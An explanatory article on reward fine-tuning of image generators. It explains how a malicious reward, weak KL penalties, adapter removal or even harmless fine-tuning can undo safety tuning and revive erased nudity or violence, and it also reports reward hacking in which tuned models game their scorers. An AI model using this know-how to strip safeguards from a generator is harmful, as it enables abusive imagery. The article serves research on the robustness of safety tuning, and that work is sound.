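# Malicious rewards and the loss of safety tuning in image generators

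## How a reward changes an image generator

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training on images and their captions. Some developers, including the makers of Stable Diffusion, release open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Developers use it to make pictures more attractive or match the prompt more closely. They also use it for safety tuning, which is meant to make a model produce less harmful content.

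An image generator can be fine-tuned without new pictures. The trainer picks a reward function, which is any rule or model that scores images, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that its own images score higher. Most published work rewards things like correct object counts or pleasing composition. But the procedure works just as well with a reward that favours explicit or violent images, so it could be used to undo safety tuning. How serious this threat is depends on how the procedure changes the model, and small, harmless examples can show most of the important details.

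### From noise to picture

As Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to real images in many small steps until almost nothing but noise remains, and teaching a neural network, the denoiser, to undo those steps. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, with the prompt as an extra input. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result into pixels at the end.

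Flow models, now the more common design in new image generators, use a straight path between noise and picture. If a pixel has the value 0.8 in a real photograph and is paired with a random noise value of −0.4, its value halfway between them is 0.2, and its velocity, the rate of change from picture to noise, is −1.2. The network learns to predict that velocity from the half-noisy picture. To generate a picture, the program follows the path backwards, starting at −0.4 and subtracting −1.2 to reach 0.8. But many photographs could have led to the same half-noisy picture, so the network predicts an average over them. The program therefore has to move in short steps and get a new velocity from the network after each one.

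*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) describes diffusion and flow samplers with one equation, in which the amount of fresh randomness added at each step can vary. Diffusion samplers often add some, but flow samplers usually add none, so the prompt and the starting noise alone determine their output. This difference causes problems for reward fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights, and therefore the direction of every step. It can update all the weights, or it can keep them fixed and train a small set of added weights called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For example, if a layer has a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, an adapter can add the product of a 1,000 by 4 grid and a 4 by 1,000 grid, so training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter is a small file that people can share separately, but it works only with the original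 model.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

Ordinary fine-tuning continues the model's original kind of training on new example images. Reward fine-tuning instead trains the model to produce images that score higher. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual loop: generate several outputs for the same prompt, score each, compare each score with the group's average, update the model, and repeat.

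Suppose the reward is the share of blue in the picture and the prompt asks for a bowl on a table. The model makes four images, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.224. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives standardised scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two bluer images more likely and the other two less likely, and it gives three times as much weight to the bluest image as to the second bluest.

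When sampling includes fresh randomness, each denoising step is a random draw around the network's prediction, so the program can compute how probable that step was. The update raises the probability of every step that led to a high-scoring image and lowers the probability of steps that led to a low-scoring one, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Over many rounds, the bowls turn blue, or the tablecloth does, or a window full of sky appears behind the table, because the reward depends only on how much blue the image contains.

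Because the scores are standardised, small differences between images can affect training as strongly as large ones. Scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, for example, yield the same four standardised values as before. If all four images score the same, the group provides no training signal.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each denoising step as a decision and needs only a score for the finished image. Diffusion-DPO (Bram Wallace and colleagues, 2023) needs no separate reward model and learns directly from pairs of images made for the same prompt, with one image in each pair marked as preferred. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method of generating images and scoring them to flow models, by adding randomness to their sampling in a way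 that leaves the distribution of images unchanged. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports training 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

These algorithms work the same way whatever the score measures. Black and colleagues showed this clearly with file size. They rewarded one model for images that compress into small files and another for images that compress badly, changing only the direction of the reward. The first model dropped backgrounds and smoothed what was left. The second produced sharp edges and fine-grained noise, and with enough training its images lost all recognisable content. Captions in ordinary datasets don't mention file size, so a user could hardly have asked for either result in a prompt. Black and colleagues also acknowledged, without details, that people could use the method maliciously.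 Microsoft researchers have since tried a harmful reward on a safety-tuned Stable Diffusion.

The score can come from almost any source. For Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues used an object detector to check counts and positions, a comparison of the text in the image with the requested text, and PickScore, a reward model. A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually people's choices between images. It can also learn unintended preferences, including one for sexualised pictures of women.

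A reward score only approximates what the trainer wants, so training can raise the score without improving the images in the way the trainer intended. This is called reward hacking. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator when a description of its image by LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the tuned generator began to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Malicious trainers face the same problem, because a reward for harmful images can also produce pictures that score well but show nothing recognizable.

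### What the reward can amplify

If the reward were the only goal, the best possible model would produce nothing but its top-scoring image. Trainers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward fine-tuning. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the distribution of images from the fine-tuned model, p₀ the distribution from the reference model, and β the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over images x from the fine-tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the new model often makes what the old one rarely made.

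This objective has an exact solution, which Uehara and colleagues give in their tutorial:

q(x) = p₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

The optimal distribution q multiplies each image's old probability by exp(R/β), where R is the image's reward, and divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) shows why no other distribution does better. With β included, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(p ‖ q), where p is the fine-tuned model's distribution. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals q.

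Suppose the reward is 1 for an image that contains a kite and 0 for any other, with β = 0.2. The reward then multiplies the weight of each image with a kite by exp(5), about 148.4. If 5% of the reference model's pictures had kites, the weights are 0.05 × 148.4 = 7.42 for kites and 0.95 for everything else, so about 89% of pictures end up with kites. If only one picture in a million had a kite, the same reward raises the share to about 0.015%, or roughly one picture in 6,700.

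The first model stops at 89% because putting a kite in every picture would give a lower net value. Starting from 5%, an all-kite model earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.2 × log 20, or 0.60, for a net value of 0.40. Stopping at 89% gives a net value of 0.42. Starting from one in a million, the all-kite model would incur a penalty of 0.2 × log 1,000,000, or 2.76, which is far more than the reward.

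So a reward amplifies what the model already makes. The amount depends heavily on β, as the formula shows for three settings:

| Kite frequency before | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Only a frequency of exactly zero stays the same at every β. Safety tuning that makes a kind of image rare protects against ordinary users who type ordinary prompts. The penalty also discourages drift from the safety-tuned model, including drift back towards harmful content. But β is chosen by whoever runs the reward training, not by the people who did the safety tuning, and halving it squares the factor.

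### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an ideal trainer with a perfect penalty and unlimited samples. Real training differs in several ways. Some weaken the reward's effect and others strengthen it.

Trainers usually apply the penalty to each denoising step because the divergence between two distributions of finished pictures is hard to compute (*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, 2026). Passaro and colleagues point out that this penalizes changes in the denoising path even when the finished pictures stay the same. They add a term that compares the pictures directly and report up to 29% more diversity at equal or lower drift. In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the stepwise penalty far too weak at the noisiest steps and replaced it with one that is equally strong at every step.

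The starting noise introduces a subtler error. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that adding the stepwise penalty does not, in general, lead to the ideal distribution, because training reweights the pictures reachable from each starting noise but cannot change how often each starting noise comes up. For example, if there are two equally common kinds of starting noise, and 10% of pictures from the first have kites but none from the second do, then 5% of all pictures have kites. The ideal formula with β = 0.2 would raise this to 89%. Reweighting within each kind raises the first to 94% but leaves the second at zero, which gives 47% overall. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that the bias is largest in flow models, where the starting noise determines the picture. Uehara and colleagues state a theorem that the stepwise objective reaches the ideal distribution, but their version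 also adjusts the distribution of the starting noise, which common methods keep fixed. *Adjoint Matching* corrects the error by training with a particular amount of randomness that makes the finished picture independent of the starting noise.

The formula raises the probability of a one-in-a-million picture to one in 6,700, but a picture has to appear during training to earn a reward. A training run that draws a few tens of thousands of pictures will most likely never produce this one. By itself, this would make the reward less likely to amplify rare content than the formula suggests.

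Rewarding an image generator for some prompts can also change its pictures for others, because all prompts and subjects share the same weights. Changes in content that the fine-tuning did not target are called transfer. Before fine-tuning, the model used by Black and colleagues never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It improved on them anyway, which Black and colleagues attribute to learning carried over from easier prompts. Liu and colleagues measured transfer for Flow-GRPO. Training on 60 classes of object raised accuracy on 20 other classes from 64% to 90%, and training on pictures of two to four objects raised accuracy at drawing five or six from 13% to 48%. Transfer can also be unwelcome. Nearly all of the pictures in the animal experiment drifted towards a cartoon style that nobody had rewarded on purpose.

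Accordingly, Uehara and colleagues say that one advantage of reward fine-tuning is that it reaches high-scoring samples the original model seldom produces. I don't think this overturns the lesson of the kites, because the model could already draw both dolphins and bicycles and lacked only the combination. Neither experiment tests how far transfer extends to subjects that a model has hardly seen.

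The penalty is optional. Black and colleagues used none and chose by eye the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. They cited earlier work suggesting that a penalty might do little more than stopping early does. Liu and colleagues disagree, and they have better evidence, at least for flow models. When they rewarded correct object counts, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. An automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer. When PickScore was the reward, leaving out the penalty did not visibly harm quality, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results.

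A malicious trainer faces the same choice of penalty. A weak penalty, or none, allows the largest shift in content but risks ruined or monotonous pictures. A well-chosen penalty keeps the model useful, which is presumably what someone who wants many harmful pictures would prefer.

### Three kinds of access

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by how much of a model they can see, from just its finished pictures to all its parameters and code. For malicious rewards, it is more useful to sort people by which part of the training they control.

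Someone who holds the weights controls the reward, the penalty, when training stops, and whether to keep any filter that came with the model. Wei and colleagues describe full access as common in the open-source community, where finished models are public. The original developer doesn't take part in the training and may never learn of it, so any protection has to be built into the weights.

With a hosted tuning service, the customer supplies the training material, such as example images or preference pairs, and the provider trains the model on its computers. The customer decides what the model is tuned towards, within the limits of what the service accepts. The provider can screen uploads, refuse a job, test the tuned model before handing over access, and close accounts.

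A person who contributes preference data has the least control. Developers collect people's choices between images, and a contributor can mark the worse image as the better one or consistently favour a certain kind of content. The contributor can't change the model directly, and everyone else's honest choices dilute theirs. But the developer then unknowingly does the harmful training and distributes the result to every user of the model, whereas a privately tuned copy affects only the people who obtain it.

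### How researchers measure the change

The central measure is the harmful-output rate, the share of images generated from a fixed set of prompts that a classifier or a human judges harmful. If a model makes ten images for each of 100 prompts and the classifier flags 180 of them, the rate is 18%. Two rates are comparable only when the prompts and the judge are the same. If the classifier that measures the rate also served as the reward, some of the increase may come from images that merely fool it, like the captioned turtles.

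A test that finds no harmful images can't distinguish a model that is unable to make them from one that makes them rarely, and the two respond very differently to a malicious reward. A model that produces a harmful image once in 1,000 tries has more than a one in three chance of producing none in a test of 1,000 images. Under the ideal formula with β = 0.2, a suitable reward would raise that model's rate to 13%.

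Researchers also check whether the model still works as an image generator. The most common measure of quality is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those lists across two sets of pictures:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each picture is represented by a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give an FID of 2. A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike. The comparison set is often real photographs, but it can also be pictures from the reference model, in which case FID measures drift from that model.

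The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the image's list and the prompt's, sometimes multiplied by a constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues mention that some trainers also use the score as a reward, which means it is no longer an independent check. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar overlap between reward and evaluation in their PickScore experiment, where the quality ratings stayed high while the variety of the images collapsed.

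Neither FID nor the CLIP score measures harm. A sharp violent picture that matches a violent prompt can do well on both, so good values after malicious fine-tuning mean that the generator still works.

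## What safety tuning changes in an image generator

Some safeguards don't change a generator's weights. A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts, and an output filter checks the finished picture. Wei and colleagues describe both as widely used controls that need no fine-tuning. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily disable it because the model's code and weights were public. Customers of a hosted service can't disable the filter, because it runs on the provider's computers.

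The filter also missed many unsafe images while it was on. Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, tested it on three sets of prompts, and a separate nudity detector classified 82%, 58% and 93% of the results as safe.

Developers who want every downloaded copy of an open-weight model to include a safeguard therefore have to change the weights. They can train the model to avoid a named subject, train it to favor safe pictures over unsafe ones, or reward it during training for producing safe pictures.

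### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is safety tuning that tries to remove one subject, such as nudity, from what a model can draw. An early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the subject's name, not example pictures.

ESD exploits the way diffusion models follow prompts. At each step the network predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference is the prompt's contribution, and the sampler normally exaggerates it, a technique called classifier-free guidance. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy to predict

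ε₀(x, t) − η × [ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

whenever the prompt is c, the name of the unwanted subject. Here x is the half-noisy picture at step t, ε₀ is the frozen copy's prediction with or without c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. So the model learns to start from the prediction for no prompt at all and move away from the subject.

Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the original network predicts 0.3 without a prompt and 0.5 with the subject's name, so the name adds 0.2. A sampler that doubles this contribution uses 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. With η = 1, ESD trains the network to predict 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the same prompt. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.3, the sampler now uses 0.3 + 2 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.1, which steers the picture away from the subject.

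Gandikota and colleagues derive this target from a distribution over whole pictures:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c | x)^η

Here x is a finished picture, p₀(x) is its probability under the original model, and p₀(c | x) is the probability that the picture shows the subject. If p₀(c | x) is 0.9 for one picture and 0.01 for another, then with η = 1 the first becomes 90 times less likely relative to the second. Like the reward in the kite example, the formula reweights pictures that the model can already make and sets none of their probabilities to zero. Even perfect erasure by this formula only makes the subject rare, and a later reward can raise its probability again.

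Which weights to tune depends on what is being removed. The prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers. Tuning only those layers works well for removing an artist's style, because the style appears mostly when a prompt names the artist. Nudity often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues tuned the other layers to remove it.

Stronger erasure did more damage to pictures of unrelated subjects. At η = 1, ESD removed 83% of nudity cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and reduced that accuracy by 34%. Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 13% for the erased object and from 78% to 63% for the other nine. Erasure worked less well on churches. Accuracy fell only from 74% to 54%, and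 the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

Erasure is also narrow. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a ready-made ESD model with nudity erased on prompts for seven categories of harm. It produced harmful pictures 48% of the time, against 51% for the original model. When they used ESD to erase 723 harmful concepts at once, the rate fell to 10%, but only because the model could hardly draw anything. FID rose from 70 to 117, and the CLIP score dropped from 34 to 19.

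Researchers have since varied ESD's target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes some methods that steer the unwanted subject towards a broader category instead of away from itself. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes among its comparisons an older method that adapts ESD's target to the velocities that flow models predict, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline.

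### Preferring the safe picture

AlignGuard, first released as SafetyDPO, covers many more subjects by learning from pairs of pictures. A language model writes a caption around one of the 723 harmful concepts, then rewrites it to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. A caption about two men fighting in a street might become one about two men dancing there. The generator being tuned makes a picture from each caption. Liu and colleagues made 23,690 caption pairs and kept 8,000 for testing.

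They train on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. Let d be the change in the model's denoising error on a picture, compared with the reference model. For each pair, the training minimises

−log σ(β × (d_unsafe − d_safe))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β sets how much a given difference matters. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 10, and the error falls by 0.1 on the safe picture and rises by 0.1 on the unsafe one, the loss drops to 0.13. The model gets better at denoising the safe picture and worse at denoising its counterpart.

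Training uses each pair of pictures twice. With the harmful caption, the safe picture is the preferred answer, so the model learns to ignore the harmful part of a request. That alone could teach it to ignore captions in general, so Liu and colleagues also train on the same two pictures with the harmless caption, which the safe picture matches. Leaving out this second use raised the harmful-output rate from 7% to 16% and made the pictures worse. Using a plain black picture as the preferred answer, the nearest equivalent of a chatbot's refusal, raised the harmful-output rate to 21% and the FID from 71 to 85.

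Liu and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each of the seven categories, then combine them using a procedure called Co-Merge. They run 100 harmful prompts, drawn equally from the categories, through the model with each adapter in turn. At each position in the adapter, they record which of the seven responds most strongly to each prompt. The merged adapter takes its weights for that position from the adapter that had the strongest response most often. The merged adapter is no larger than a single adapter.

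On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the merged adapter did better in every category than the adapter trained for that category alone:

| Category | Harmful-output rate before | Own adapter only | Merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 49% | 11% | 6% |
| Harassment | 48% | 16% | 6% |
| Violence | 54% | 16% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 59% | 25% | 7% |
| Sexual | 54% | 16% | 7% |
| Shocking | 52% | 19% | 8% |
| Illegal activity | 44% | 12% | 4% |

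These rates were measured on the 8,000 test pairs, whose captions come from the same source as the training captions. But the method also reduced the rate, from 41% to 6%, on 200 concepts that were not used in training.

The separate adapters also reduced harmful output in categories they weren't trained on. The adapter for sexual content cut the rate for violence from 54% to 25%, and the hate adapter brought every category below 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as the blood in pictures of both violence and self-harm. If so, safety tuning in one category changes features that others depend on, and harmful fine-tuning in one category might affect others in the same way.

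### Rewarding safe pictures

The reward training that could make a generator more harmful can also make it safer. ShieldDiff trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, using a reward that combines the CLIP score with a nudity score from a detector called NudeNet. The nudity score gives different body parts different weights. Han and colleagues included the CLIP score because training on the nudity score alone made the pictures worse and less faithful to their prompts.

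*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate model to judge safety. It starts from HPSv2, an existing reward model that, like CLIP, compares texts and pictures as lists of numbers. The program averages the lists for a few safe descriptions and subtracts the average for unsafe ones, which gives a direction that represents safety. When a prompt's list points against this direction, the program shifts it towards safety before comparing it with the picture.

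Suppose each list has just two numbers, the first for the scene and the second for safety. A harmful prompt might be (0.8, −0.6). A picture that matches it exactly would normally score 1, and a safe picture of the same scene, (0.8, 0.6), would score 0.28. Adding one unit of safety changes the prompt to (0.8, 0.4), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling to length one. The harmful picture now scores 0.45 and the safe one 0.98. Training proceeds in groups, as in the blue-bowl example, so the model learns to draw the safe version of the requested scene.

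Kumar and colleagues showed why the shift is useful by also testing a cruder reward, which penalised any match between the picture and a harmful prompt. This reward cut the average nudity score from 0.99 to 0.018 but raised FID from 91 to 167, because a picture can fail to match a prompt simply by being incoherent. The shifted reward cut the nudity score to 0.002 with a FID of 99.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) also uses a safety reward, but leaves the generator's weights frozen and trains a small separate controller. Every few steps during generation, the controller estimates whether the picture is becoming harmful. It then sets how strongly to subtract the part of the network's prediction that the prompt and a description of unsafe content have in common. The reward favours safer and better-looking pictures and penalises unnecessary interference.

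Han and Lee present the frozen generator as an advantage because the controller can work with many models. It is also a weakness when the weights are open, because a user can run the generator without the controller. Han and Lee tested the controller against an attacker who switches to a harmful prompt halfway through generation and disturbs the half-finished picture. The controller kept the harmful-output rate between 28% and 48%, compared with 60% to 72% for the plain model. This is useful for a hosted service, but an attacker who can alter half-finished pictures on their own computer could also turn the controller off.

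### What the reported rates measure

All these methods have results on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce harmful pictures. The table gives harmful-output rates before and after each safeguard, along with FID, for which lower is better.

| Method | Base model | Harm counted | Rate before | Rate after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
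| ESD, Gandikota and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | 17% | 3% | 14.5, 13.7 |
| AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Seven categories | 36% | 11% | 69.8, 71.0 |
| AlignGuard | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Seven categories | 35% | 12% | 70.5, 72.0 |
| AlignGuard | SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model | Seven categories | 31% | 8% | 68.9, 75.2 |
| ShieldDiff, Han and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, sexual prompts only | Not reported | 2% | 19.6, 24.6 |
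| SafeDiffusion-R1, Kumar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Seven categories | 49% | 18% | 37.4, 52.3 |
| Controller, Han and Lee | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Seven categories | 41% | 21% | 14.4, 15.8 |
| Controller | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Seven categories | 42% | 19% | 14.1, 16.5 |
| Controller | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Seven categories | 44% | 23% | 14.0, 16.3 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different classifiers to decide what counts as harmful, and Han and Lee tested on only 647 of the prompts. FID varies even more with the test. Before any tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a FID of 14.5, 19.6 or 37.4, depending on who measured it, so the FID values are mainly useful for showing the change within a row.

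ESD's reported improvement in FID looks doubtful. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD slightly improved FID, possibly because the comparison photographs contained no nudity. But in later tests, Liu and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues each found that it made FID a little worse.

SafeDiffusion-R1 has the largest rise in FID of the methods that change weights. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on the model's own pictures, which differ from the photographs used for comparison. They point instead to a rise in accuracy from 42% to 48% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects, colours and positions. Some of that gain probably comes from more than 7,000 training prompts that resemble GenEval's. Training on nudity prompts alone still raised accuracy to 44%, so the safety reward did not harm accuracy.

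SafeDiffusion-R1's two headline safety figures, 18% harmful pictures and 15 exposed body parts detected by NudeNet, come from different versions of the model. The version in the table had the 18% rate and cut NudeNet's detections from 646 to 31. The other version, steered only by unsafe descriptions during training, reached 15 detections, but 33% of its pictures were harmful across the seven categories. Despite the large drop in nudity, its harassment rate was 40%, slightly above the original model's 38%.

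ShieldDiff's low rate should be read with some caution because NudeNet supplied both the reward and the measurement. In a separate test with prompts designed to get past safeguards, NudeNet flagged 3.3% of ShieldDiff's pictures. Han and colleagues checked these by hand and found that all were false alarms. That check doesn't rule out the opposite error, in which the model learns to make nude pictures that NudeNet misses. SafeDiffusion-R1 avoids this overlap by taking its reward from HPSv2 and its measurements from other classifiers. Han and Lee trained and tested their controller with the same detectors, but repeated the test with a classifier not used in training.

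Prompts designed to get past safeguards are a harder test than I2P because they look innocent but still lead to harmful pictures. Liu and colleagues used four methods to find such prompts, and 43% to 67% of the original model's pictures were harmful, compared with 21% to 43% for ESD and 7% to 12% for AlignGuard. The ESD figures are direct evidence that the model could still make much of what the tuning had suppressed. With AlignGuard, these prompts produced fewer harmful pictures, but that doesn't establish that the model had lost the ability to make them.

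### The same weights and new weights

All these tests leave the safeguarded model's weights unchanged and estimate how often a user's prompts would produce harmful pictures. If the weights are open, a person can also train the model further, and the current rate is a poor guide to how much training would bring the harmful pictures back.

If a model learned a subject well and then received a safety adapter that steers it away from that subject, subtracting the adapter's weights would completely restore the old behaviour. A model that had never learned the subject would have to learn it from new pictures or through a long search guided by reward.

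Liu and colleagues recommend adding the adapter's weights to the original ones before release and publishing only the sum, so that nobody can simply remove the adapter. They claim only that this makes the tuning hard to reverse without retraining. This also has to be done before the first release, since anyone who wants an untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 can use the copies already in circulation.

Gandikota and colleagues made the bolder claim that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights. The claim is fair when ESD is compared with a filter, because ESD leaves no separate part to switch off. But they tested the removal of nudity only by prompting the model, and later researchers found that even harmless fine-tuning can bring erased content back. Microsoft's researchers reversed AlignGuard's tuning with a harmful reward.

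To test whether the safety tuning lasts, researchers would have to fine-tune the safe model again, state the method and amount of training, and then repeat the same prompts. They would also need to give the original model the same training, because some kinds of fine-tuning make any model more harmful, even one without safety tuning.

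## Harmless fine-tuning that brings suppressed content back

A safety-tuned generator can start making harmful pictures again after fine-tuning on harmless data with no reward. Kim, Choi and colleagues at KAIST reported an early case in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024). They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, then fine-tuned the model on captioned Pokémon pictures, which show no people. Before and after the fine-tuning, they used a classifier to check whether the model's images were unsafe and a separate detector to find exposed body parts.

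The outcome depended on whether the erasure and the later fine-tuning each changed all the weights or trained only a LoRA adapter:

| Erasure | Pokémon training | Unsafe images before and after | Exposed body parts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adapter | 3.90%, 20.02% | 0.74%, 5.78% |
| All weights | All weights | 9.20%, 13.6% | 1.80%, 2.88% |
| All weights | Adapter | 9.20%, 8.92% | 1.80%, 2.28% |

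In the last combination, the share of unsafe images fell slightly, although the detector found a little more nudity. The classifier flagged 73.6% of the images before the erasure, so even the largest rise, after the Pokémon training, brought back less than a quarter of what ESD had removed.

Kim and colleagues also gave the original model the same training, to check whether the new pictures would make any model more explicit. This test used a different mix of prompts and two more sets of pictures, one from the anime series Naruto and one of anime drawings that were sometimes suggestive but never explicit. It also included SDD, an erasure method that trains the model to treat the subject's name like an empty prompt. The table shows the share of images with exposed body parts:

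| Model | Before training | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After suggestive anime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, adapter | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, adapter | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

The rate fell for the original model and rose for every erased one, so the increase came mostly from losing the safety tuning. But fine-tuning on the suggestive drawings raised the original model's rate on a separate set of harmless prompts from 14% to 23%, so the model also learned some nudity from them.

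### The safety tuning goes first

The unsafe content returned before the model learned the new style. Kim and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images rose steeply at the start of training, while the output's resemblance to the Pokémon pictures grew slowly. They infer that training first moves the weights back towards their original values and only later teaches the model to draw cartoons.

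The researchers subtracted the Pokémon adapter from the original model to test whether it partly reverses the safety adapter. If it does, the subtraction should have an effect similar to safety tuning. Suppose the safety adapter lowered a weight from 1.0 to 0.6. If the Pokémon adapter then adds 0.3, the weight rises to 0.9, close to its original value. Subtracting 0.3 from the original weight instead gives 0.7, close to the safety-tuned value. In the sample pictures, the subtraction reduced nudity somewhat, even when the model was prompted for it.

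Kim and colleagues trained two adapters on the same five photographs of sneakers, one on top of the safety-tuned model and the other on the original model. They then attached each adapter to the original model, which produced harmful images 62% of the time with the first and 32% with the second. Since both adapters learned from the same photographs, the difference must come from the safety tuning that was present while the first one trained.

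FLUX.1, a newer open-weight flow model, also produced more explicit images after training on the Pokémon pictures. The share of images containing an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures had no signatures. This is weaker evidence about safety tuning because the developer of FLUX.1 has not disclosed how much safety tuning the model received.

### Keeping the safety adapter out of training

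If later training reverses the safety adapter because the adapter is there, one remedy is to take it out first. Modular LoRA, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, detaches the safety adapter, trains the new adapter on the original model, and then adds both to the original weights:

final weights = original weights + safety adapter + new adapter

Modular LoRA trains the new adapter without the safety adapter, so the new adapter has nothing to reverse. Averaged over the three picture sets, models with ESD adapters produced exposed body parts in 6.1% of images with Modular LoRA and 17.1% with ordinary adapter training. For SDD, the figures were 1.8% and 29.1%. The method worked less well on a broader range of harmful content, where ESD's rate rose from 41.4% to 48.7% with Modular LoRA and to 66.6% without it. The model learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

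Modular LoRA works only if whoever does the fine-tuning trains the unprotected model and then reattaches the safety adapter. A hosted service can do this for every customer. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to publish the unprotected weights and rely on users to put the adapter back. AlignGuard's developers recommend the opposite, which is to merge the adapter into the weights before release. Kim and colleagues call Modular LoRA an intermediate solution.

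### Erased faces that come back

At MIT, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods and named the effect concept resurgence. They erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object, one film character or four categories of unsafe content, and then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen subjects of the same general kind. A model with 100 celebrities erased, for example, trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased content in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after this fine-tuning:

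| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4%, 95.0% | 19.2%, 99.0% | 54.7%, 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6%, 96.5% | 0.0%, 35.5% | Not measured |
| EraseDiff | 0.0%, 69.3% | 0.2%, 99.5% | 31.7%, 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5%, 89.3% | 39.9%, 99.9% | 40.3%, 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3%, 93.9% | 83.1%, 91.3% | 84.0%, 87.2% |
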